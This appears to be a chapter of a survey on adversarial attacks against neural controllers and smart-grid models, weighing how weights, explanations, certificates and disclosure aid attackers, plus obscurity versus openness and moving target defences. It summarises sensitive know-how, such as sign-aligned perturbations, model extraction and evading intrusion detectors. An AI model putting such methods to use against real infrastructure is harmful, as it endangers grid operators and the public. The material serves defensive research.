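A neural controller can respond strongly to small, coordinated changes in its inputs. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a dissertation by Sánchez Collado (2026), describes such adversarial inputs as a refined form of false data injection. The attacker targets the weaknesses of the neural network as well as the limits of the alarm.

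Near a given state, a ReLU network is a linear function of its inputs, so a small change δ in the inputs changes the command by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d. If the attacker can shift each input by at most ε, the largest possible change in the command is ε·(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). To achieve it, the attacker must shift every input by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight. If all weights have the same size |w|, the largest change is ε·|w|·d, whereas shifts of size ε with random signs typically change the command by only ε·|w|·√d.

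Knowing the signs therefore increases the effect of the noise by a factor of √d, where d is the number of inputs. The cruise controller has three varying inputs, so the factor is only 1.7 and an attacker gains little from studying the network. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 inputs, so the factor is 960, and noise that is harmless when random can be dangerous when an attacker chooses it.

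The same calculation gives a rough comparison of attackers with different access:

- A white-box attacker can compute every sign from the weights and gets the full effect.
- A black-box attacker can find the signs by changing one input at a time. This takes four queries for the cruise controller and 921,601 for the image, although cleverer methods need fewer.
- A transfer attacker takes the signs from a substitute network. If 60% of them are right, the wrong ones cancel part of the effect and 20% remains, which is still 192 times the effect of random noise on the image.

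Real networks have weights of different sizes and are linear only over small regions, so these figures indicate only the general pattern. That pattern suggests that cameras are the weak point. They have the most inputs, and few equations relate their pixels the way H relates meter readings, so a detector has less to check.

Falsification typically treats the controller as a black box, so it offers some evidence about what an outsider can find without the weights. Shi and colleagues' tool found its first safety violation 12.8 times faster on average than an established tool, and its success rate was 83.5% higher with the same number of attempts. The testers had unlimited access to simulated systems, so an attacker who can only watch a real machine would probably do much worse.

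### Opponents that don't tamper with anything

An attacker may also share the road or airspace with the controller and behave in ways the controller handles badly, without having to alter any signal. The attacker can be another neural network, trained by reinforcement learning to make the controller fail. This training requires many runs against the controller or a good copy of it, but not access to its weights.

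The cruise control benchmark shows how much it can matter if an opponent chooses how the lead car drives. The benchmark's lead car brakes at only 2 m/s², so a following car can hold its speed for the full five seconds without breaking the distance rule. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s², the same following car ends up about 7 m behind it, where the rule requires 52 m. A controller that brakes would do better, but the benchmark's proof does not establish how much better. A proof that covers an opponent has to hold for every manoeuvre the lead car could make.

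### How far robust training helps

The usual defence for image classifiers is to train the network on adversarial inputs, so that small changes no longer alter its output. For a controller, a less sensitive output is not always safer. Take the plant x′ = 1.5x + u with the controller u = −kx, and let the attacker shift each reading by up to ε. Starting from zero, the attacker can push the state to almost

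kε/(1 − |1.5 − k|).

| Controller gain k | Largest change in one command | Largest change in the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6ε | 6ε |
| 1 | ε | 2ε |
| 1.5 | 1.5ε | 1.5ε |
| 2 | 2ε | 4ε |

The controller with a gain of 0.6 reacts least to false readings, but it lets the attacker do the most damage because it also reacts too weakly to real deviations. Training should therefore limit the attack's effect on the plant over a whole run, not just the change in a single command.

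The training that Junnarkar and colleagues used on the simulated pendulum is a step in this direction, and it modestly enlarged the provable area. However, it dealt with disturbances to the plant, not falsified readings.

A proof can also cover falsified readings. The earlier Lyapunov example used the same plant and a gain of 1, with commands limited to 1. If the attacker can shift each reading by at most 0.9, a state that starts between −1.8 and 1.8 stays in that range. In the worst case, the state is 1.8 and the sensor shows 0.9, so the command is −0.9 and the next state is 1.8 again. The bound holds even if the attacker knows every weight in the network.

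The engineer still has to justify the limit of 0.9. An alarm on the residual isn't enough to do that, because an attacker who knows H can shift the estimate by any amount without changing the residual. Protecting one sensor can help. If the attacker can't alter the second meter in the two-meter grid, the largest undetected error in the estimate is 0.22, however much the attacker knows.

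## How much do explanations and disclosures help attackers?

An attacker who knows a power grid's equations can shift the operator's estimate of the grid's state without raising an alarm, and one who knows a neural network's weights can find the inputs to which its output is most sensitive. Owners sometimes supply this kind of knowledge themselves by publishing a model's weights or training data, explaining individual decisions, releasing certificates or announcing that the model has a defence.

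To find out what a disclosure gives away, researchers have to run the same attack with and without it. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of privacy attacks that use explanations, define the difference in essence as

Δ = M(o, e, K, Q) − M(o, K, Q).

Here M is the attack's success, o the model's ordinary output, e the explanation, K the attacker's other knowledge and Q the number of queries. Many studies also change the attack method when they add the explanation, so their results do not isolate Δ.

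### Weights and training data

Publishing a model's weights helps attackers most. An attacker who has the weights can compute explanations and certificates and test whether the model resists attack, so disclosing those separately matters mainly while the weights are secret. In the rough estimate for camera images, an attack using a substitute network that got 60% of the gradient signs right achieved a fifth of the full effect, so publishing the weights would make that attack five times as strong.

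An attacker who has a model's training data can use it to build a substitute for that model. Fenaux and colleagues studied attackers whose substitutes were trained on the same public images as the target models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an attack called VNI-FGSM raised the error rate of undefended models from 6% to 86% without querying the models or using their weights. Every attacker had the training data, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from having it.

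A control system's training records may also reveal how the plant behaves. They usually contain commands and the plant's responses, and under ideal conditions a short record is enough to predict the behavior of a linear plant. A manufacturer that keeps its controller's weights secret but publishes its test logs may therefore give attackers the plant model they need for a covert attack.

### What one explanation reveals

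Explanations of single decisions take several forms. A gradient shows how strongly the output responds to each input, feature-importance scores rank the inputs by influence, and a counterfactual gives a small adjustment to the inputs that would have changed the decision.

Gradients can speed up model extraction. An attacker who sees only the controller's commands needs four queries to work out how the cruise controller responds near a given state, and 921,601 for a controller that works from a camera image. An attacker who also sees the gradient needs one query in either case.

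In experiments on image classifiers, explanations also greatly reduced the number of queries needed to copy a model. Oksuz and colleagues report that Milli and colleagues copied a handwritten-digit classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only a label. Miura and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier to 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries instead of 20 million. The reduction would probably be smaller for a controller than for the digit classifier, because a controller's ordinary output is already a precise number rather than one of ten labels.

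Counterfactual explanations reveal thresholds because they identify changes to the input that would have changed the decision. Suppose a decision tree brakes if the car ahead is closer than some distance between 0 and 100 m. An attacker who sees only whether the car brakes can halve the range with each query, and needs ten queries to find the threshold to within 0.1 m. An explanation that the car would not have braked at 60 m or more reveals the threshold after one query. Khouna and colleagues used counterfactuals to recover entire decision trees exactly, often with far fewer queries than an earlier method. Otto and colleagues recovered linear classifiers exactly. A designer who chooses a simple controller because people can read it should therefore expect that outsiders who receive counterfactuals can copy it.

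Explanations tend to help attackers less in comparisons that isolate their effect. Yan and colleagues trained copies of a model on its predictions alone and on its predictions and explanations together. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes the second approach as a search for a copy that matches both the predictions and the explanations. Adding explanations raised the copy's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on two simple image sets and at most 9.3 points on two harder ones.

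Explanations can also show an attacker which inputs to change. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) tested this on models that compare compiled programs. Attacks that used explanations succeeded more often than the baseline in almost all tests. They usually needed a similar number of changes, although in one test the guided attack inserted 152 instructions and the baseline 83.5.

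### Five ways an explanation reaches an attacker

Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five routes:

- The system returns an explanation in answer to the attacker's own query.
- The attacker derives one from the system's ordinary outputs, for example by training a substitute and explaining that.
- The attacker obtains a report that the system produced for somebody else.
- The attacker has privileged access, perhaps as a developer.
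- The owner releases a simplified model that explains the whole system.

Switching off the explanation feature closes the first route but leaves the second open. It also does nothing about reports that already exist, which can expose the inputs behind a decision. A common importance score, the Shapley value, has a simple form for a linear model whose inputs vary independently:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ),

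where wᵢ is the weight of input i, xᵢ its value in this case and mᵢ its average. If a factory's report gives a temperature a score of 4, and the attacker knows that the weight is 0.5 and the average 20 °C, the temperature must have been 28 °C. Toma and Kikuchi proved that exact recovery is possible for linear regression. The leak does not depend on whether the case was in the training data, so defences that protect training records do not prevent it.

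In other studies, explanations helped attackers little. Pixel-level explanations did not help one extraction method copy an image model. Pawelczyk and colleagues used counterfactuals to guess whether particular people's records were in the training data. Their best reported attack identified about 5% of the people whose records were included, while misidentifying 1% of those whose records were not, and it did little better than chance on several other combinations of data and method. Liu and colleagues built a much stronger attack on training records, but a version without explanations also beat older methods by a wide margin, so part of the improvement came from the new procedure rather than the explanations.

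### Explanations and attacks on smart-grid models

In a dissertation, Sánchez Collado tested whether explanations make it easier to attack models for power grids. The targets included four network intrusion detectors, a model that recognises disturbances in power signals and a camera system that reads the status displays of industrial controllers. For most targets, Sánchez Collado used several explanation methods. SHAP and LIME estimate each input's influence on a decision. LRP, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients trace influence through a neural network. Two other importance scores rank the inputs of tree-based models.

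The clearest comparisons come from attacks that corrupt training data. In these attacks, the attacker added noise of the same relative size either to randomly chosen inputs or to the inputs an explanation method ranked highest. The SV and MMS detectors in the table monitor two kinds of substation traffic.

| Model and measure | No attack | Random inputs | Inputs chosen with one explanation method |
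|---|---|---|---|
| SV detector, attacks mistaken for normal traffic | 81 | 97 | 182 to 197 |
| MMS detector, attacks mistaken for normal traffic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Power signals, disturbances mistaken for normal | 26 | 1,063 | 141 (LIME) to 1,056 (SHAP) |
| Power signals, overall accuracy | 98% | 69% | 39% (LIME) to 80% (SHAP) |

On the SV detector, the random attack caused 16 extra errors and the guided attacks caused 101 to 116, about six or seven times as many. This advantage disappeared when the attacker pooled the inputs that several methods ranked highest. The total number of errors was then 77 to 83, about the same as without an attack.

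On power signals, how much explanations helped depended on the attacker's goal. No attack guided by explanations hid more disturbances than random noise did, but the noise cut the model's accuracy to 69%, which an operator would probably notice. An attack on the 43 inputs that both SHAP and LRP ranked highly hid 276 disturbances on average while accuracy stayed at 97%. That average is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 372. For an attacker who only wants to make the model useless, LIME was a much better guide than chance, while SHAP was worse than chance.

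These results concern a model's integrity and, where overall accuracy collapses, its availability. Sánchez Collado also measured availability in a more realistic attack that falsified the time signal. The attack lowered the SV detector's accuracy from 99.5% to 93.3% at worst, but there was no version without explanations to compare it with. In the camera tests, the guided attack and a blind sweep both succeeded every time, whether raising false alarms or hiding real ones.

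The evidence on confidentiality is mixed. An attacker who copied the detector for Siemens traffic and generated explanations of the copy reduced the original's accuracy from 98.9% to 68.4%. This attack used the second of the five routes, since the detector itself released no explanations, but again there was no unguided attack for comparison. In another test, the attacker hid a model's secrets in images that organisations share with each other. The explanation-guided attack could hide only a few characters per image before it damaged the images or disturbed the classifier, while an unguided attack hid up to 1,000 with almost no effect.

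Sánchez Collado concludes that explanations systematically expand what an attacker can do. The measurements support only the weaker claim that explanations sometimes make an attack more efficient or harder to notice. None of the targets was a controller, but an operator who doesn't receive an intrusion alarm may fail to stop an attack on one.

### Certificates as information for attackers

A robustness certificate for an image classifier gives a radius r around an image and guarantees that no change smaller than r alters the predicted class. An attacker who knows r can therefore skip that region when searching for an image that fools the classifier. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that does this. Once the attack finds an image that fools the classifier, it uses that image's certificate as well. This certificate guarantees the same wrong class for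 nearby images, so the attack can move closer to the original image and still fool the classifier.

Cullen and colleagues report that their attack found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and that its median change was more than 10% smaller. Smaller changes are harder to detect. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the median change was 1.14, compared with 2.05 for a standard attack. But the new attack succeeded on 63% of the images, compared with 82% for the standard one. The medians include only successful attacks, so part of the difference may be because the images on which the new attack succeeded were easier.

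The certificates remained valid, since every successful change was larger than the guaranteed radius. Cullen and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping certificates secret, along with the class probabilities, from which an attacker can reconstruct them. For one common method, which averages the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an image,

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are cautious estimates of the probabilities of the two likeliest classes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Hiding r achieves little if the service returns the probabilities and the attacker knows σ.

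The experiment measured how useful a certificate is in an attacker's search, not the harm of publishing it. The attacker already had access to the model's gradients and could have computed the certificates itself. An attacker who saw only labels and published certificates would learn something new from the certificates, but Cullen and colleagues did not test one.

Attackers can get similar hints from a proof about a control loop. In the Lyapunov example, the proof shows that shifting each reading by up to 0.9 cannot push the state out of the certified range. The state grows without bound only if the shifts can exceed 1, so the published limit is close to what a successful attack requires. Attackers would learn less from a more conservative proof, but so would engineers who need to know how accurate the sensor must be. An attacker who knows the plant and the controller could work out the limit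 without the proof.

Certificates can also mislead the people who rely on them. In *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), a manipulated image received the wrong label with a certified radius of 0.24, larger than the original image's 0.13. The certificate guaranteed that similar images would get the same label, which is no evidence that the label was right. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) adds that rounding errors can make a computed radius unsound even if the underlying theorem is sound.

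### What it costs to reveal that a defence exists

Fenaux and colleagues studied a much smaller disclosure, revealing only that a model has a defence. They ran nine transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 181 image models, of which they counted 92 as undefended and 89 as defended. The attacker could prepare each attack on a defended or an undefended substitute model.

Attacks usually worked better when the substitute model and the target were both defended or both undefended. Averaged over the nine attacks, a defended substitute added 8.1 points to the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models, and an undefended one added 2.5. Against undefended models, the undefended substitute added 71.4 points and the defended one 19.3. The substitute did not need the same defence as the target, or an especially strong one. Two of the weakest attacks did not follow this pattern against defended ImageNet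 models.

Each side therefore wants to know the other's choice, which makes the situation a game. The table gives the share of ImageNet images that the target misclassifies under VNI-FGSM. The attacker wants to raise this share and the defender wants to lower it. Without an attack, the share would be 24.22% for undefended models and 28.34% for defended ones.

| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
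|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

In the simultaneous version (a Nash game), neither side sees the other's choice. If the defender always used a defended model, the attacker would match it and cause 36.41% errors. The defender can do slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model, with a probability q that makes both substitutes equally good for the attacker:

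58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q).

This gives q = 0.215. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever substitute the attacker picks.

In the leader-follower version (a Stackelberg game), the defender chooses which kind of model to use, and the attacker learns the choice before responding. The error rate would be 58.16% with an undefended model and 36.41% with a defended one, so the defender picks the defended model. Disclosure raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, from 36.07% to 36.41%.

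This loss comes from revealing the choice itself. The defender could announce the probability of 21.5% without losing anything, because an attacker who knows it still cannot get more than 36.07%. Fenaux and colleagues rule out this option by requiring the leader to commit to a single choice. In principle, then, a company could publish its policy on defences and keep secret which model handles each request.

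On CIFAR-10, disclosing the use of a defence gives a competent attacker no advantage under the same attack. A defended model makes fewer errors whichever substitute model the attacker uses, so a competent attacker would expect a defence anyway. Secrecy helps only if the attacker wrongly assumes there is no defence; the model's error rate is then 15.7% instead of 29.5%.

Across all nine attacks and both image sets, disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, disclosure made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped by 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet, or nine of the 5,000 test images.

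The defence reduces accuracy far more than disclosing it does. On unaltered images, undefended CIFAR-10 models averaged 94.0% accuracy and defended ones 87.7%. On ImageNet, the figures were 75.8% and 71.7%. If the attacker uses VNI-FGSM with a matching substitute, a defended CIFAR-10 model makes fewer errors overall only when the attacker alters more than about 10% of the images. That calculation weights all errors equally, which would be wrong for a car that fails to detect a pedestrian.

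None of these percentages applies directly to controllers. A classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next, but a controller may correct a bad command a moment later, or its small errors may add up and push the plant out of its safe set. The trade-offs of robust training may also differ in a closed loop, where a less sensitive controller is not always safer.

### How explanations help defenders

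Owners can use the same information to repair a system before anyone attacks it. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey of more than 70 publications by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, lists debugging, audits and the detection of bias and errors among the uses of explanations. In Sánchez Collado's work, explanations showed that one intrusion detector depended heavily on devices' fixed addresses. An attacker could exploit that dependence, but the owner could also remove it. When the system changed the addresses for each connection, the detector relied more on message content and kept an accuracy of about 95%. Researchers have also long used saliency maps, which highlight the most influential parts of an image, to detect manipulated inputs.

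Defenders cannot always trust an explanation. Pachl and colleagues survey attacks that change an input so that the model's decision stays almost the same but the explanation changes. After a crash, such an attack could lead an investigator to blame the wrong sensor. Most of these attacks require the model's architecture and weights, so publishing the weights can make the explanations less reliable as evidence. They also found little research on time series, the kind of data that most controllers receive.

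## Does keeping a design secret protect it?

An owner who keeps a controller's weights, explanations and certificates secret denies attackers information they could use. But security engineers have distrusted secret designs since the 19th century. They prefer to assume that attackers know the design and to hide only a short key, because a leaked key is easy to replace. A learned controller has no such key, so this advice only partly applies to it.

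### Why engineers hide keys rather than designs

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers. The most famous, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system must not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Another is that its users can change the key at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people often forget how these two requirements work together. Suppose an enemy captures one of an army's 1,000 cipher machines. The army can send out a new key the same day if security depends on the key, but it has to replace all 1,000 machines if security depends on the design. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes more generally that every secret is a potential weakness, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

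Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to assume that attackers know the design, but not to publish it. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder went further in 1975 with their principle of open design, in a passage reproduced in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017). They argued that reviewers can examine an open design without weakening it, that sceptical users can check it for themselves, and that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. They also recorded a dissenting view, common among people used to military security, that a secret design makes an attack harder and more likely to be detected.

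### Does a learned controller have anything like a key?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to learned models. The paper allows a defence to depend on a small secret if the owner can efficiently generate a new one after a leak and attackers cannot extract it through queries. The table applies similar tests to five things a control system's owner might keep secret.

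| Secret | Can the owner replace it cheaply? | Can an outsider work it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | yes | not in practice, if it is long enough |
| Network weights | no | approximately, from queries |
| Plant equations | no | approximately, from the plant's signals |
| Alarm threshold | yes, within a narrow range | partly |
| Fresh random test signal | yes, at every step | only by reading the commands |

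Retraining a network changes its weights but may not remove the weaknesses an attacker has learned to exploit. Fenaux and colleagues showed that a substitute trained on the same data as the target can be enough for a successful attack. An attacker who has stolen the old weights probably has a similarly good substitute for the new network. The plant is even harder to change, because a car's mass or a grid's power lines stay much the same for years.

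Openness also achieves less for a neural network than for a cipher. *Increased security through open source* (2008) asks whether Kerckhoffs's principle covers only a system's design or also its implementation, though the two hardly differed in 1883. A manufacturer could publish a network's architecture and training method as its design and keep the weights secret. But nobody can judge a neural controller from its architecture alone, because the weights determine how it behaves. Cryptographers can judge a cipher without knowing the key, whereas reviewers of a controller need the weights, which are also the information that helps attackers most.

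Some parts of a control system can still rely on small, replaceable secrets. In the two-meter grid, an attacker whose model of the second meter is off by 10% can shift the estimate by 10.3 before the residual reaches the alarm threshold of 1. If the operator secretly varies the threshold between 0.5 and 1, a cautious attacker must keep the residual below 0.5, which limits the shift to about 5.1. An attacker with an exact model triggers no alarm at any threshold.

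A random test signal works better against replay attacks. For the car whose speed changes each second by exactly the commanded amount, the controller can randomly raise or lower each command by 0.1 m/s. Old speed readings then match each new command with a probability of one half, so a replay has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 checks. The designer can publish everything about this defence except the future random values. The signal makes the ride slightly rougher, and it does not stop a covert attacker, whose false readings still respond to the controller's commands.

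Encryption gives the signals themselves a key. *Designing Optimal Key Lengths and Control Laws for Encrypted Control Systems* (2021) chooses the shortest key that prevents an eavesdropper from identifying the plant to a given precision during the system's life. According to *Sample Identifying Complexity of Encrypted Control Systems Under Least Squares Identification* (2022), if the key changes at every time step, breaking N encrypted samples takes a time of

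τ = 2^λ·N/Υ,

where λ is the security level in bits and Υ the attacker's computing speed. If an attacker needs 1,000 samples and can perform 10¹⁸ operations per second, a level of 80 bits holds for about 38 years. But encryption hides only the signals. Anyone who can watch the car from the roadside, or buy one, can measure how it moves.

### The argument for openness

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that hiding a well-protected design can make it harder to attack, and they do not call for disclosing every detail. They object to relying on secrecy, because it gives owners a false sense of security and indirectly weakens their systems. Openness lets outsiders find and report flaws. It also encourages designers to state which threats a system does not protect against, so users know where not to rely on it.

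Supporters of openness rely mainly on the experience of security researchers, much of which nobody has written down. For example, organisations published people's search records and film-viewing histories, believing that removing the names protected those people. Organisations became more careful only after outside researchers showed that they could identify individuals in the anonymised data. The example also shows a limit of openness, since nobody could take back the published data.

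Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, provide a theoretical argument. The two papers share an author, so they are not entirely independent. In the model, hackers choose between an open system, which costs nothing to examine, and a closed one, which costs effort. Some hackers report the flaws they find, and others exploit them for a reward that is usually larger. Among those who examine the same system, hacker i finds a flaw first with probability

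pᵢ = w(sᵢ)/Σⱼ w(sⱼ),

where s is skill and the weight w increases with it.

Keeping a design secret deters both hackers who would report a flaw and hackers who would exploit it, but it can deter the reporters more. Suppose there are 900 reporters and 100 exploiters, all equally skilled. If 1% of the reporters and 20% of the exploiters value a discovery enough to justify examining a closed system, 9 reporters and 20 exploiters examine it, and the probability that an exploiter finds the flaw first is 69%. The other 891 reporters and 80 exploiters examine an open system, where that probability is 8%.

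Park and Park prove that closed systems are more likely to fall to exploiters when there are enough hackers and when exploiters tend to have larger rewards. With only two hackers, a closed system can escape attention if examining it is expensive. If a discovery is worth 10 to an exploiter, competing with an equally skilled rival for the open system is worth 5 on average, so the exploiter will prefer the closed system only if examining it costs less than 5. A unique industrial controller that requires expensive equipment to study might therefore benefit from obscurity, at least until someone has a strong reason to attack it.

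### One attack now, or security over years

Fenaux and colleagues studied a narrower disclosure and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that revealing whether a model had a defence sometimes helped the attacker slightly. However, they measured the success of a single attack on fixed models, which left no opportunity for repairs. Park and Park ask who finds a flaw first, and assume that a reported flaw leads to a repair. Both results can be true of the same system, because a disclosure can make attacks slightly more successful today but make the system safer over several years.

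*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, by the legal scholar Peter Swire, explains the difference by how often attackers can try. Secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well against attackers who can probe repeatedly and learn from each attempt. Even if attackers learn nothing, a secret that defeats 95% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of failing at least once in 50. An attacker can easily make those attempts on a car in a private garage, whereas each attempt on a live power grid could raise an alarm. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a response to Swire, agrees that this distinction is worth discussing but says it slightly misses the point of the slogan.

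*Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) disputes Kerckhoffs's principle more directly. Modern cryptography assumes that attackers will find any practical attack that exists, but real attackers have limited time and ingenuity. Pavlovic argues that defenders should exploit these limits by studying attackers and adapting to them. An attacker needs only one way into a system, but once inside has to hide every trace, because the defender needs to find only one. This is a better argument for hiding how a system detects intruders than for hiding the whole design.

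The two positions conflict when the owner cannot repair the flaws reviewers find, because publishing a flaw then helps attackers without leading to a fix. A network's sensitivity to small input changes is partly such a flaw, since defences reduce it but don't remove it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* mentions a suggestion that AI resembles biosecurity more than computer security, because its vulnerabilities are similarly hard to fix. The case for openness is therefore stronger for a safety filter, whose code engineers can correct, than for the weights of the network it protects.

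### How secrets leak

An owner who relies on secrecy has to maintain it for as long as the product is in use. Any buyer can query the product and train a copy, and someone who can read a linear plant's signals may need only a short record of them to predict the plant's behaviour.

Insiders can bypass these steps. If 50 engineers have access to a design and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is 39%. Small controllers are also easy to smuggle out. In Sánchez Collado's test, an image hid 1,000 characters (8,000 bits). At that rate, eight images could hold all 1,821 weights of the cruise controller at 32 bits per weight.

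Park and Park note that AI tools have also made the search for software flaws far more efficient and opened it to a wider range of people. If these tools make closed systems easier to examine too, secrecy will deter fewer attackers.

Open systems face a related problem, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. PentesterLab (2026) argues that finding the flaw from the repair used to take skill and time but increasingly takes only curiosity and a language model. Plants that can rarely stop for an update would stay exposed the longest. Park and Park expect AI to strengthen their result, since it may increase the rewards for exploiting flaws and reduce those for reporting them. But they do not model what happens after a discovery, and they acknowledge that the people who fix flaws are struggling to keep up.

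### What secrecy costs the defender

Fewer outsiders can check a secret system. Before the US standards agency NIST adopts a new cipher, it publishes the candidates in full and invites researchers to break them. By contrast, Hall and colleagues note that the terms of service of many AI tools prohibit or discourage the work needed to find flaws. Openness helps only if people study the system and the owner promptly fixes the flaws they find.

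Secrecy can also hide a defence's weakness from its designer. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) gives the example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes a model's gradients useless to attackers without necessarily making the model safer. For instance, the three-leaf tree from the earlier example commands 0 when the state x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and −1 just above 0.5. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a test that follows gradients finds no weakness. Yet shifting the reading from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the command from 0 to −1. An attacker could find this threshold with a few queries or a smooth substitute model.

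Partial openness may not be enough to review a learned system. Hall and colleagues point out that the training data and the measure of success are part of how a model works, so a description without them is incomplete. But training data may be private, and people can exploit a published measure. For instance, an attacker who knows an alarm's exact threshold can stay just below it.

### Moving target defence

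A moving target defence changes a system repeatedly so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. The main advantage of a key is that its owner can replace it, and this defence is meant to make parts of the design replaceable too.

Sánchez Collado tested this idea on intrusion detectors for Modbus TCP, a protocol that many industrial networks use. The detectors had come to depend on a fixed device address, which the defence replaced with a random one for each connection. The table gives the detectors' accuracy before and after the change.

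| Detector | Fixed address | Random address |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest | 99% | 95% |
| Isolation forest | 87% | 47% |
| One-class support vector machine | 48% | 26% |

The first two detectors learn from labelled examples of attacks and could use parts of each message other than the address. The other two flag departures from a usual pattern, which random addresses disrupted. Changing a system to confuse attackers can therefore make some of its attack detectors less effective.

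The random forest did start to use more of each message. The average influence of the message's length rose from 0.002 to 0.014, while the address's influence fell only from 0.021 to 0.019. But this did not protect it against inputs designed to evade detection, which reduced its accuracy to 13% and the linear support vector machine's to 0%. Sánchez Collado writes in the abstract that the defence can significantly improve robustness, but these results support this only for changes in the address. The experiment did not measure how quickly an attacker's knowledge became useless.

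In a real network, a gateway would have to translate the random addresses back into the true ones. Sánchez Collado warns that the gateway would add a modest delay, could become a single point of failure and would need maintenance, but gives no figures for these drawbacks. Delay can matter a great deal in a control loop. If the car's controller commands a speed change equal to the full difference between 30 m/s and the current speed, the car reaches 30 m/s in one second. If each measurement arrives a second late, a car that starts at 28 m/s swings between 28 and 32 m/s forever. A gateway's delay would be much shorter, but a fast controller also tolerates less delay.

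The changes also have to come faster than the attacker can learn. If 18 seconds of data are enough to identify a plant, changing it once an hour leaves the attacker almost the whole hour to use that knowledge. A plant's physical properties usually cannot change as often as a network address, which can change with every connection.

If an operator can change the plant, even a small change may help. In the two-meter grid, an attacker who knows that the second meter shows twice the state can shift the estimate without limit. If the operator changes the grid so that the meter shows 1.8 times the state, the same attack can shift the estimate by at most about 11 before raising an alarm. If the factor falls to 1, the limit is about 2.1. To change the factor, the operator might have to reroute power, which could make the grid more expensive to run.

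## Can a system be audited without exposing it to attackers?

The owner of a control system can disclose different information to different groups, rather than publish the controller's design to reviewers and attackers alike or keep it secret from both. The table shows what four groups need to know about a control system and what attackers could gain if each group's information leaked.

| Audience | What it needs | What a leak would cost |
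|---|---|---|
| Operator | limits of safe use, required sensor accuracy, alarms and logs | attackers learn how large a false reading must be to do harm |
| Regulator | safety proof, plant model, test and accident records | attackers get the plant model they need for a covert attack |
| Outside auditor | the running controller, perhaps its weights and training data | white-box attacks, and copies by competitors |
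| Public | the system's purpose, who checked it and the result | very little |

An auditor's access depends largely on whether they work for the system's owner. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a company's own teams may see everything, while outside researchers can often only query the system. But outsiders can observe behavior that controlled tests miss, so neither group has all the evidence.

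Audit findings can also be shared with a wider audience over time. Hall and colleagues describe coordinated disclosure, a common practice in computer security in which researchers report a flaw privately to the developer and publish it after a delay. The delay helps only if the developer can repair the flaw in that time, which is easier when the flaw is in a safety filter's code than in a neural network's weights.

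### True explanations that reveal little

Zhong and colleagues developed Faithful Defense, a method that gives a true reason for a decision while revealing as little as possible about the rest of the model. It works on sets of rules in which any one rule is enough to trigger a decision, such as rejecting a loan. Its explanation combines the rule that applied, which would be enough on its own, with other conditions that are true of the case.

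Suppose a controller brakes whenever the car ahead is less than 50 m away, and it brakes on a wet road at night. The explanation could be that the car ahead was less than 50 m away, the road was wet and it was dark. This is faithful in the sense that the controller brakes in every case that fits the description, but it hides that the controller would also have braked on a dry road in daylight. If the rule applied in 1,000 recorded cases and only 40 of them were on wet roads at night, someone reading the explanation learns the controller's decision in 40 cases instead of 1,000.

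The method looks for a limited number of extra conditions that make the explanation fit as few recorded cases as possible. Finding the best combination is NP-hard. A simple alternative is to keep adding whichever condition excludes the most remaining cases. This excludes at least 63% as many cases as the best combination would, and usually took less than 0.1 seconds. If an earlier explanation already fits a new query, the system repeats it and reveals nothing more.

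Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three sets of lending data against simulated attackers who could make 2,000 queries. Its explanations revealed the outcomes of fewer test cases than the bare rules did. On the two larger datasets, the attackers' copies of the model were usually less accurate too, and sometimes no better than copies made without explanations. The advantage was less clear on the smallest dataset, which had 480 loan applications. When used as rules for predicting decisions, LIME's explanations had a false-positive rate of 3 to 20%, compared with zero for Faithful Defense.

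The method slows attackers down but does not stop them. In the braking example, an attacker can change one condition at a time and see that the car still brakes on a dry road and in daylight. The attacker can then conclude that distance is the real reason, and the explanation already gives the 50 m threshold. The method also covers only yes-or-no decisions by rule-based models, so it would not work for a neural network that outputs a continuous steering command.

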